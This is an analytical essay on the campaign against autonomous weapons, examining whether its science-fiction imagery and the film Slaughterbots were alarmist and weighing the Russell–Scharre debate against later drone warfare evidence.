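When governments and experts met in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention Robocop or the Terminator in floor debate. The speakers who referred to science fiction were defending autonomous weapons. Nils Melzer, an expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks such weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". He had also linked the critics' fears with Frankenstein.

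Most of the campaigners had started from the law, although these remarks suggested that their fears came from stories. In 2008 Sharkey complained that he could see no way for a robot to tell combatants from civilians. Arkin disputed this on engineering grounds in his own research, but mentioning Frankenstein does not refute it.

Gregory McNeal's criticism is harder to dismiss. In February 2013, three months after *Losing Humanity* came out, he accused campaigners of scare tactics that relied on Hollywood archetypes, in a Forbes article called "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". Journalists had been choosing the Terminator pictures for years. But Human Rights Watch had put "killer robots" in the report's title, and campaigners kept the phrase because it got attention. They had not invented the association, but they had gained from it. Whether they also exaggerated the danger depends on what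 the report claimed, not on its cover.

### Did the campaign frighten people too much?

In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) argue that the campaign's success at alarming people has made a treaty harder to get. They use securitisation theory, developed by political scientists including Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, which concerns how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not it really is one. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to survival that requires emergency measures. Solovyeva and Hynek say that activists "over-securitise" an issue when they make it appear far more urgent than it would in a debate among experts.

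One account describes two ways in which the campaign against autonomous weapons has gained supporters. In "hybridisation", more kinds of people join the cause, and scientists who become activists begin to stress some facts and leave out others. In "grafting", campaigners link the new weapon to images from science fiction and to things that people already fear or have already banned, such as landmines. Both processes simplify a complicated type of weapon so much that governments can say they are not building what the campaign describes.

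The campaign's original call for action, in 2013, warned about weapons that "operate on their own without human supervision". This wording left room for governments to define autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". That definition would have excluded the weapons that companies were advertising, which had autonomous modes that a soldier switches on for a particular task.

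The campaign has since corrected much of this. Solovyeva and Hynek note that it increasingly drops the word "fully". Its newer definition is close to the ICRC's and covers weapons that exist.

Their evidence about films is weaker. They blame fantasies in the media on the campaign's "terrifying image" of killer robots and the secrecy around the weapons, and quote advice in a Guardian article to heed the warning of *Alien* and *The Terminator*. But that passage was prompted by an interview with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about AI in general, and doesn't mention the campaign. Newspapers were also printing Terminator references years before the campaign existed.

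Solovyeva and Hynek point out that campaigns against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers all won bans in much less than a decade. The comparison is fair, but the campaigns differ in more than how much alarm they raise. Major powers expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, and any one of them can block a treaty under the CCW's consensus rule. Lack of support is not the obstacle, since 163 states backed a UN resolution on the weapons in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*.

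Solovyeva and Hynek ask whether it is time for a calmer debate among experts that aims for the lowest common denominator. The November Review Conference partly tested that idea. According to Løvold, the pro-treaty majority gave up one demand after another, at one stage accepting "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still would not agree to the word "negotiate". Since it objected to that word even when the text might not be binding, it probably had stronger reasons than the name of a campaign, though years of alarm may have hardened its position.

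### Data instead of robots

By 2023 the campaign had found a way to discuss autonomous weapons with little mention of robots. It called the problem "digital dehumanisation", a process in which computers reduce people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) describes it as a central theme of a meeting of 68 campaigners from 29 countries in Costa Rica that February. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation on the campaign's steering committee, said the idea presents the issue as "present-day reality" rather than an abstract future problem.

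Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* places these weapons at the severe end of a scale of automated harms. A camera that wrongly identifies a shopper as a thief would be much lower on the same scale. Someone who has had trouble with a face-recognition system can understand the complaint without imagining anything, and the complaint doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. This is probably the campaign's most thorough attempt to stop sounding like science fiction, because the campaign replaces the "Terminator" picture rather than just apologising for it.

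The idea that autonomous weapons treat people as data fits some of these weapons much better than others. A drone that matches a person's shape or face to a target profile treats that person as data, but a Harpy diving at a radar has measured only a radio signal. The definition also covers a computer that refuses someone a loan, so a listener could reasonably be unsure how it relates to a weapons treaty. Most people in one of the American surveys saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human's decision, so the moral language may appeal to campaigners more than to the public.

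The campaign still used drama at times. In November 2021, Amnesty International (2021) helped launch a social media filter that showed users what killer robots "could soon be capable of", and warned of a "nightmare scenario". *Slaughterbots* had used the same approach four years earlier. The videos and articles in Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* include an interview with Giles Zamboski, a lifelike AI-generated actor. AI also wrote the questions and answers. The technology was real, but an artificial man answering questions about machines is a familiar science fiction scene.

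The slogan on the campaign's website is now "Less autonomy, more humanity", which mentions neither robots nor a ban. This matches a change in the campaign's aims. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* explains that it seeks a mixture of prohibitions and regulations instead of a full ban. The campaign now uses "killer robots" for the weapons it would prohibit, which are those that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. It would regulate the rest. This position is clearer than the one from 2013, though few newspaper readers will know that the phrase now has a narrower meaning.

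In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, director Nicole van Rooijen writes that the campaign now also covers AI systems that help people choose targets. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and ends with an autonomous weapon. The targeting systems are not science fiction, because armies already use them. But according to the campaign's own FAQ, they are not weapons and would fall outside the treaty. A diplomat who hears about both targeting systems and autonomous weapons may not know which the campaign wants governments to restrict.

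### From "prevent" to "already here"

The campaign first asked states to prevent a weapon, and its leaders now say the danger has arrived. The ICRC, which wants similar rules, makes both claims in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

| When | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mother Jones, on what the campaign opposed | Weaponry that "doesn’t actually exist yet" |
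| 2014 | Carpenter in Good Authority, on the campaign's message | Fully autonomous weapons "aren’t here yet" |
| December 2024 | Stop Killer Robots | "avert a future of autonomous killing" |
| March 2025 | Stop Killer Robots, in its FAQ | "not yet verified reports" of use, only precursors |
| Report for 2025 | Stop Killer Robots | "a present-day reality" |
| August 2026 | ICRC | "Autonomous weapons are here – and spreading fast" |
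| November 2026 | Van Rooijen, quoted by Løvold | The technology "is being deployed on the battlefield" |

Campaigners still sometimes used language that evoked science fiction. According to Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch urged governments in a 2025 report to avoid "a future of automated killing".

Some of the change reflects developments in the weapons themselves. *10 Things You Should Know About Killer Robots*, an early explainer from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, answered the question of whether such robots existed with "They definitely could—very soon." The group's later *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* says that killer robots felt "closer to science fiction" when the UN talks began in 2014, but that loitering munitions able to identify and strike targets autonomously have since appeared in battle.

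The new wording answers temporal distancing well, since a government can't postpone a danger that is already present. But it weakens the case for a pre-emptive ban, which a campaign leader called "the only viable solution" in Human Rights Watch (2013). Banning a weapon that nobody has yet requires little sacrifice, because no army has to destroy a stockpile and no company loses an order. If the weapons are in use, the campaign is asking Russia and Ukraine to give them up during a war.

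It also weakens the early argument that the machines would not work well enough. The same 2013 article quoted experts who saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, then or "in the foreseeable future". Once armies have the weapons, a manufacturer can answer that argument with test results. The campaign now has more reason to rely on the moral objection to letting a machine select a person to kill, which does not depend on how well the machine works.

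Telling people that the weapons are spreading could make them want some, as mentioning foreign rivals did in Gallup's survey. Nobody has tested the campaign's wording for this effect, but "here and spreading fast" gives readers much the same reason to worry about falling behind.

A treaty is still possible. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, but they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after long use, when campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs. Campaigners who stop arguing for prevention can instead point to the weapons' victims, if they can identify them.

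The campaign has few cases to point to so far. In 2025 it said in its FAQ that it had found no verified use, and its director wrote of "a present-day reality". The deaths in Zaporizhzhia had not yet happened, and the account of the test near Chasiv Yar was not yet public. The director may have been thinking of targeting software as well, which was certainly in use, and her statement in November 2026 referred to "AI in the targeting cycle". But a reader who took her to mean weapons that choose people to kill would have found very little evidence. Sceptics who remember the careless retellings of the Libyan case are likely to check such claims.

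Campaigners can say both "prevent" and "already here" without contradicting themselves if they specify which weapons they mean. For decades, armies have had autonomous weapons that attack radars and missiles, but weapons that hunt individual people in large numbers are still largely preventable. The ICRC's title makes this distinction by applying "prevent" only to "unacceptable" weapons. Human Rights Watch is more explicit on its killer robots topic page, which says that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but with limits on their types, how long they operate, and where. That wording would make a poor slogan, but it gives sceptics much less to object to.

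## When a warning is alarmist: the dispute over the film Slaughterbots

Critics accused the campaigners of scare tactics, and the campaigners answered that the danger was real. Both could be right, because people can exaggerate a real danger. A warning is alarmist if it presents a harm as more likely, more severe or nearer than the evidence supports. It is also alarmist if it makes people seem more helpless than they are by leaving out existing remedies.

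A warning is alarmist if it claims more than the evidence supports, whether or not it comes true. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this winter, and the dam holds. She gave it a 95% chance of holding, so the outcome hardly counts against her. If a colleague with the same evidence says the dam will certainly fail, he is being alarmist even if it does fail, because nothing he knew justified certainty. A long record of forecasts would be a much better way to judge either of them than a single winter, but people who warn about a new weapon don't have such a record.

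### When a warning is worth giving

A warning can be worth giving even if the disaster probably won't happen. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed disaster does 50, and a warning prevents all of the disaster's harm. If the probability of disaster is p, staying silent does 50p units of harm on average. Warning does 1 − p, because the alarm is false whenever no disaster was coming. Warning is therefore better when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51 (about 2%).

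Someone who warned every time the probability was 3% would raise 97 false alarms in every 100 warnings. Those false alarms would do 97 units of harm in total, while staying silent all 100 times would do 150. This justifies speaking up but not exaggerating, so a person who thinks the probability is 3% should give that figure.

The 2% threshold depends heavily on the numbers, all of them invented, as a few changes show.

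| Case | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed disaster | Share of the loss a warning prevents | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 50 | All | 2% |
| False alarms also cost credibility | 10 | 50 | All | 17% |
| People mostly ignore the warning | 1 | 50 | One fifth | 9% |
| Enormous loss | 1 | 1,000,000 | All | 0.0001% |

For campaigners, the most important correction is probably to account for lost credibility. People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if it is true and comes from someone else. The tenth false alarm may therefore do much more harm than the first, and treating them all as equally harmful understates the problem.

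The last row shows the opposite difficulty. As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so an unlimited loss would justify a warning about anything possible, however unlikely. It would also justify contradictory warnings, such as that autonomous weapons might end civilisation and that banning them might let a tyrant conquer the world. The calculation is useful only with a limited loss and an honest estimate of the probability.

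### A film against films

Informed people disagreed sharply about whether Russell's 2017 film *Slaughterbots* was alarmist. Russell told Crowder that he and others were failing to get their idea of the risk across to the public, the media and the officials who make decisions. He wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it was used. The production company came up with the central character, an arms manufacturer's chief executive, and probably the title. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

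Slaughterbots lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, a chief executive demonstrates on stage a quadcopter that fits in his hand, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. It flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. In the other, unknown attackers use such machines to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Stuart Russell appears at the end to say that people can still prevent this.

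Russell had complained that films made autonomous weapons look imaginary, but he responded with a film about a fictional company whose drone was entirely computer-generated. The film worked in some ways. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that it soon had millions of views, and that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. The claim about the stills is his impression, not a count. If he is right, readers were at least seeing a small flying machine, which is much closer to the real weapons than a Terminator is.

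Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's presentation in the film was real. Russell says this shows how far the technology had come by 2017, and people who knew the field evidently saw nothing impossible in the presentation. But the film also misled some of the people best able to judge it. At the UN meeting where it premiered, the Russian ambassador made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole subject as science fiction.

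A sequel, *Slaughterbots: If Human: kill()*, followed in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's campaign page now applies the fictional name "slaughterbots" to any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. A reader who learns that "slaughterbots" have been used in battle could easily picture the film's palm-sized killer drones, which nobody has documented in any war.

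### Why Russell speaks of mass destruction

Russell worried less about weapons hitting the wrong people than about what happens when nobody has to supervise each weapon. He came to think that the emphasis on accidents had been a strategic mistake because it drew attention away from this problem. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion people without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer, and "It's the same with death."

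In Issues in Science and Technology he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He imagines a million of them in a shipping container. They would just about fit in a forty-foot container, which holds roughly 67 cubic metres. Each drone would have a space about four centimetres across in every direction, with no room for packing or a launcher.

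Such a weapon could kill selectively, which a nuclear bomb can't. Russell suggests that a swarm might kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. An attacker could raise the number of deaths gradually, from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing a line that would obviously call for a response.

Russell calls the container "speculative". The firm part of his argument is that autonomy removes the need for one pilot per drone. The rest depends on whether anyone would build so many drones, whether the drones would get past defenses, and who would end up with them.

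### Paul Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, attacked those points a month after the premiere. His article appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and his institute, the Center for a New American Security, carries the opening as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called the film "very much science fiction" and thought it worked very well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

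The ambassador had used nearly the same words, but Scharre meant something different. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary that sides with him, he agreed that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions about what people would do with it:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
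- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He judged these to range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all from the institute that had funded the film. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, a 2018 blog post, reproduces long passages of their reply. A good deal of evidence has emerged in the almost nine years since this exchange.

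### Whether governments would mass-produce them

Russell and his co-authors answered that mass production had already begun. They pointed to the Switchblade, the American loitering munition that Britain later ordered. It is designed to attack people, has a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and came with a launcher for several at once. They admitted that it needed a radio link and was not fully autonomous, but expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and more numerous. They also cited a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 small, unarmed drones called Perdix. Russell and his colleagues doubted that anyone would need 103 of them in close formation just for reconnaissance. That inference seems weak, since unarmed drones could also serve as decoys.

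Nicholas Weaver was a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver, 2017), he estimated that with $10 million he could develop a slaughterbot that cost about $200 to make, provided he made enough of them. The airframe and camera would account for about $45 of that. The estimate was rough, and Weaver had not built such a weapon, but he knew the parts, and his figures suggested that money would not be the obstacle.

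Three years after the film, a sceptical commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that no one seemed to be publicly developing drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, which suggested that "it’s really not so easy or useful". This was a fair point, though a military developing them might not announce it.

The war in Ukraine has since shown that governments will produce small, lethal drones in huge numbers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had doubted him when he first promised one million. In November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) reported that Ukraine had made about 8 to 9 million FPV drones (small aircraft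 that a pilot flies by watching their camera feed) that year, or more than 20,000 a day.

These claims come from a country at war, which wants to convince its enemies that it can manufacture at scale and persuade its allies to fund that manufacturing. The reporting can also be careless. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) relays a ministry statement that deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times the earlier level. The statement describes deliveries rather than production, and growth to 3.7 times is an increase of 270%, not 370%. But even if the true output were half of what officials say, it would be far beyond anything on sale in 2017.

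Scharre's objection had two parts, though, and only the first looks wrong. The drones from Ukraine's factories are bigger than the ones in the film, nearly all of them need a pilot, and soldiers mostly use them against other soldiers and their vehicles. Nobody has shown that any government is stockpiling small autonomous drones to massacre a population. But the millions of FPV drones make Russell's fear somewhat more plausible, since a government that wanted such a stockpile would already have the factories and could concentrate on the software. In October 2026 Powers also mentioned a deal that gives British developers of AI drone swarms access to battlefield data from Ukraine. Nobody yet knows whether they can make thousands of drones attack reliably without pilots.

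### Whether any defence works

In the film, the chief executive boasts that nothing can stop his product. Crowder asked Russell whether he agreed with the claim or meant it as salesmanship. "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" Russell answered, but he added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time. He thought drones that hunted other drones might work, but they would have to be placed in advance almost everywhere an attacker might strike.

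Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against the film's drones a "farce". The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

Russell and his colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, Germany's bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had a very strong incentive to defend itself, but they wrote that after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, and less effective than they had been nine months earlier.

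The example is striking, but it ends in 1941. By the end of August 1944, British guns with radar and new fuses, helped by fighter aircraft, were shooting down most of the V-1 flying bombs that Germany sent against London. The V-1 is the closer comparison because it had no pilot. The full history suggests that defenders can catch up, but that it may take years and many people die in the meantime. This supports Russell and his co-authors' narrower point that nobody should count on a cheap defence of whole cities arriving quickly.

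Defences have improved a great deal since 2017. Powers's article shows interceptor drones from the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, which says they cost under $2,000 each and bring down Russian long-range attack drones. Nets have become common over roads near the front. The Modern War Institute at West Point had suggested that if slaughterbots became widespread, states might "just hang nets everywhere". It still argued for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and noted that attackers could adapt too, for instance by striking from a distance or using chemical weapons.

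An interceptor that works against a large drone on its way to a city may not work well against a swarm of tiny ones. If an attacker could build drones for Weaver's figure of $200 each, 10,000 of them would cost $2 million. Sending one $2,000 interceptor against each would cost $20 million, and the interceptors would have to be in the right city at the right moment. Jamming would not help much against drones that have no radio link.

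Good defences have failed against much smaller attacks. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got past Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences and struck two oil sites, halving the country's output of crude oil and gas, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The drones were probably not fully autonomous. The attack shows that a couple of dozen weapons can seriously damage fixed targets when the defenders are unprepared, though people are harder to hit than oil sites because they are smaller and can take shelter indoors.

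Chicken wire is therefore a more useful defence than it sounds for a window or a parliament building, but it would do little to protect a crowd at a bus stop. Weaver noted early on that American military research aimed to protect convoys from swarms, but he found no comparable work for civilian places, where police can't fire lasers over a street and would consider a million-dollar system outrageously expensive. He wanted many small research grants for cheap defences that would at worst annoy or injure a bystander.

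### Whether terrorists could get them and use them together

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he wrote that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. The parts were already too common, just as cars are too common for anyone to stop a terrorist from driving one into a crowd. He did not dismiss the danger from terrorists, but he doubted that they would get a weapon as good as the one in the film, or that a treaty would help against the ones they could make themselves.

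Russell and his co-authors thought manufacturers would sell so many of the weapons that a black market would follow. They wrote that micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that nobody would need to train or feed a soldier for each one. They estimated that the armed group Islamic State had a $2 billion budget in 2015, probably enough for millions of drones. At $200 each, it could buy 10 million, but only if it spent its whole budget on them and smugglers charged no more than the factory. If it spent a twentieth of its budget and paid $1,000 for each, it would get 100,000, which is still alarming.

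The two sides disagreed less about home-made weapons than their titles suggest. Russell told Crowder that it would get easier for small groups to make autonomous weapons in small quantities, and he didn't expect a treaty to stop them. He compared such a treaty to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to know who is placing a big order. He wanted drone manufacturers to check their customers in the same way.

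In late 2019 Russell also took part in a private meeting where supporters and opponents of a ban considered a narrower rule. States could set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, which would make small ones meant for killing individual people illegal. The precedent was an 1868 agreement that banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Major powers could still keep autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thought the rule would be better than nothing, but feared that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would probably appear anyway.

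Since then, armed groups have adopted drones on a scale that would have surprised many people in 2017, though mostly without military-grade equipment. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos from Mali in which small attack drones dive at Russian military vehicles. Separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate filmed the videos during a joint assault on Mali's army and its Russian allies. In Colombia, drone attacks more than doubled in early 2026, according to *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). *Lessons from Africa’s Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups in Africa an advantage over governments, and that governments will need several layers of defence.

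The film was wrong about how terrorists would get their weapons. Its terrorists get hold of a military product, while the groups in Mali used drones that anyone can buy. Scharre was right that governments could not keep such drones from these groups. His confidence that governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists remains largely untested, because nobody has yet put the weapon in the film on the market.

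It was odd to question the assumption about large, coordinated attacks after 11 September 2001, when 19 men hijacked four airliners in one morning. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key part in late October 2025, when a branch of Islamic State in West Africa attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once.

The attacks are still much smaller than the ones Russell had in mind. In 2018 Scharre listed two early examples, an attack by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. The attack on the Saudi oil sites, which Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed, involved 18 drones. Russell and his colleagues had argued that armed groups could use weapons by the thousand only if the weapons were autonomous. The drones in the Malian videos had pilots, so they are consistent with that argument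 but don't confirm it. As Russell said, a group with a few dozen drones can use human pilots, and nobody has yet seen what such a group would do with software that could replace a thousand of them.

### A dispute about institutions

Scharre wrote a final response in February 2018, and its opening appears in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He said he wanted to clarify where he disagreed with Russell and his colleagues, not to continue the argument. Both sides had looked at the same technology and agreed about what was feasible. He thought their differences were as much about politics and how institutions respond to new technology as about science and engineering.

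This seems right, and it explains why more engineering evidence would not have ended the argument. Demonstrating a working slaughterbot would not have shown whether a government would order a million of them, or whether a customs officer would notice a container full of them. Scharre expected armies to see little use for a weapon that kills crowds, and expected states to guard such weapons and defend against them if anyone built them. Russell expected an arms race to override such restraint, because each government would fear that others were getting ahead.

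In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre also predicted that armed groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and would eventually use drones that cooperate in swarms. He thought it unlikely that these groups would gain enough scale and capability to make "weapons of mass destruction" a reasonable description. So far he has been right about both the growth and the limit. However, he gave no date, so his forecast about the limit could be proved wrong but never confirmed.

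He did worry about autonomous weapons in general. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), he told listeners to imagine the Terminator "and then just throw that away". But he took seriously the risk that a dictator might use autonomous weapons on civilians, because soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people, as some did when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems react to one another too quickly for people to step in. Automated share trading has already caused sudden crashes in much the same way.

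### How far the film was alarmist

The film was not alarmist in suggesting that someone could build the weapon. Scharre granted that the technology existed, and Weaver thought the weapon would not be hard to mass-produce.

It is harder to say whether the film overstated the likelihood of massacres, because it shows one happening and viewers can't tell from that whether Russell thought the chance was 2% or 90%. He was willing to estimate the chance of a ban within ten years, which he put at less than even in the interview with Crowder. An estimate for massacres would have let people judge his warning, and even a low one might have justified it. If a false alarm only wasted some diplomats' time, a chance of a few per cent could well be enough. If the treaty also took away weapons that would have saved lives, the chance would need to be higher.

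The film probably overstated how near the danger was. It gives no date, but in the film the weapon is already on sale. Russell's guess of under two years assumed a wartime crash programme, and no government is known to have run one, so he has not been proved wrong. But many of the two million people who had watched the film by December 2017 must have expected similar attacks soon, and nine years later the attacks it shows have not happened.

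The film exaggerates most clearly about remedies. Viewers could discount the chief executive's boast as a sales pitch, but the rest of the film supports it, since nobody stops any of the attacks. Then Russell appears and asks for a ban. A viewer would not learn that nets, interceptors or checks on customers could help. Weaver believed in the danger as firmly as Russell did, but he thought the weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to start on defences at once. People who had been told that only a treaty could save them would have had little reason to ask for defences.

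### The Reith lecture

Russell gave the same warning to a much larger audience in 2021, in the second of his four Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. The lecture was called "The Future Role of AI in Warfare". Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist at the University of Surrey, criticised the lecture on the day it was broadcast, and Keith Scott of De Montfort University criticised it in a conference paper the following year.

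Scott's main complaint in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* is that the broadcast was unbalanced. He describes Russell as an expert but not a neutral one, because Russell had campaigned for a ban and helped to make *Slaughterbots*, which Scott thinks took a "deliberately extreme position". He timed the broadcast and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 74% of it, while ten audience members shared about seven minutes. Scott argues that the broadcast gave listeners the impression of an open debate when they were hearing one man's case.

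Scott acknowledges that a lecturer usually does most of the talking. His own figures also weaken his suggestion that the choice of speaker hid the military's thinking from listeners. An air commodore, the head of AI at the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and a director at a defence contractor took up nearly five of those seven minutes.

Scott is more convincing when he says that the lecture was narrower than its title. It covered autonomous weapons, but armies expect to use AI for much else. Scott mentions supplies, maintenance, driverless deliveries and software that helps commanders compare plans. Supply and other support work is a large part of what armies do. By one count, only 11% of American troops in the Iraq war in 2005 were combat forces. A listener new to the subject might have concluded that killing was the main military use of AI. That would be a distortion, but a different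 one from exaggerating the danger of the weapons.

Scott overstates Russell's position in turn. He says that Russell wants to stop all research in the field and is too fixated on weapons to consider AI as a planning tool. That may be true of the lecture, but in 2017 Russell had told Crowder that AI could help armies with logistics, tactics, strategy and intelligence analysis, and that he did not want to ban it from the military. Scott does have a point about research on autonomous weapons themselves, because it's hard to learn how to stop them if nobody is allowed to study them.

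He also writes that Russell may have been discussing "a currently non-existent threat". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper, where he accepts that a Kargu-2 had been used in Libya and calls the use of such weapons by terrorists a real threat. His forecast was more careful. He expected Western armies, which have legal advisers and slow procurement, to apply AI to supply chains long before they applied it to anything like slaughterbots, and he thought it entirely probable that their adversaries would be less scrupulous. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit that forecast quite well.

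Leveringhaus thought the lecture left out more important dangers. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, he says AI could speed up the militarisation of space and make it possible to fight over resources at the poles or in the deep ocean. He accepts that one could make a case for banning small autonomous weapons that target people. But he doubts they pose any special problem, since people can abuse any weapon, and automated weapons that are already legal also attack without direct supervision.

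Russell would presumably answer that autonomous weapons are a special problem because a few people could launch a thousand drones, whereas firing a thousand rifles takes a thousand people, some of whom may refuse or tell someone. Scharre, who had no wish to defend the film, worries about dictators for the same reason. Leveringhaus is right that some automated weapons also work without supervision, but a ship's missile defence protects one ship and can't search a city for people.

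He has a better case against comparing autonomous weapons to weapons of mass destruction, because even supporters of the comparison justify it in conflicting ways. The Future of Life Institute admits in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that "weapons of mass destruction" has no agreed definition, and says that autonomous weapons differ from nuclear and chemical ones because they would not be indiscriminate. It uses the term anyway because a few people could kill a great many cheaply. Zachary Kallenborn, in his conversation with Russell for the institute, gave nearly the opposite reason. He said that weapons of mass destruction do great harm that their users can't control, and he thought large swarms would do the same. The institute also mentions a more exact term on its 2018 page, "scalable weapons of mass killing", but says that hardly anyone uses it.
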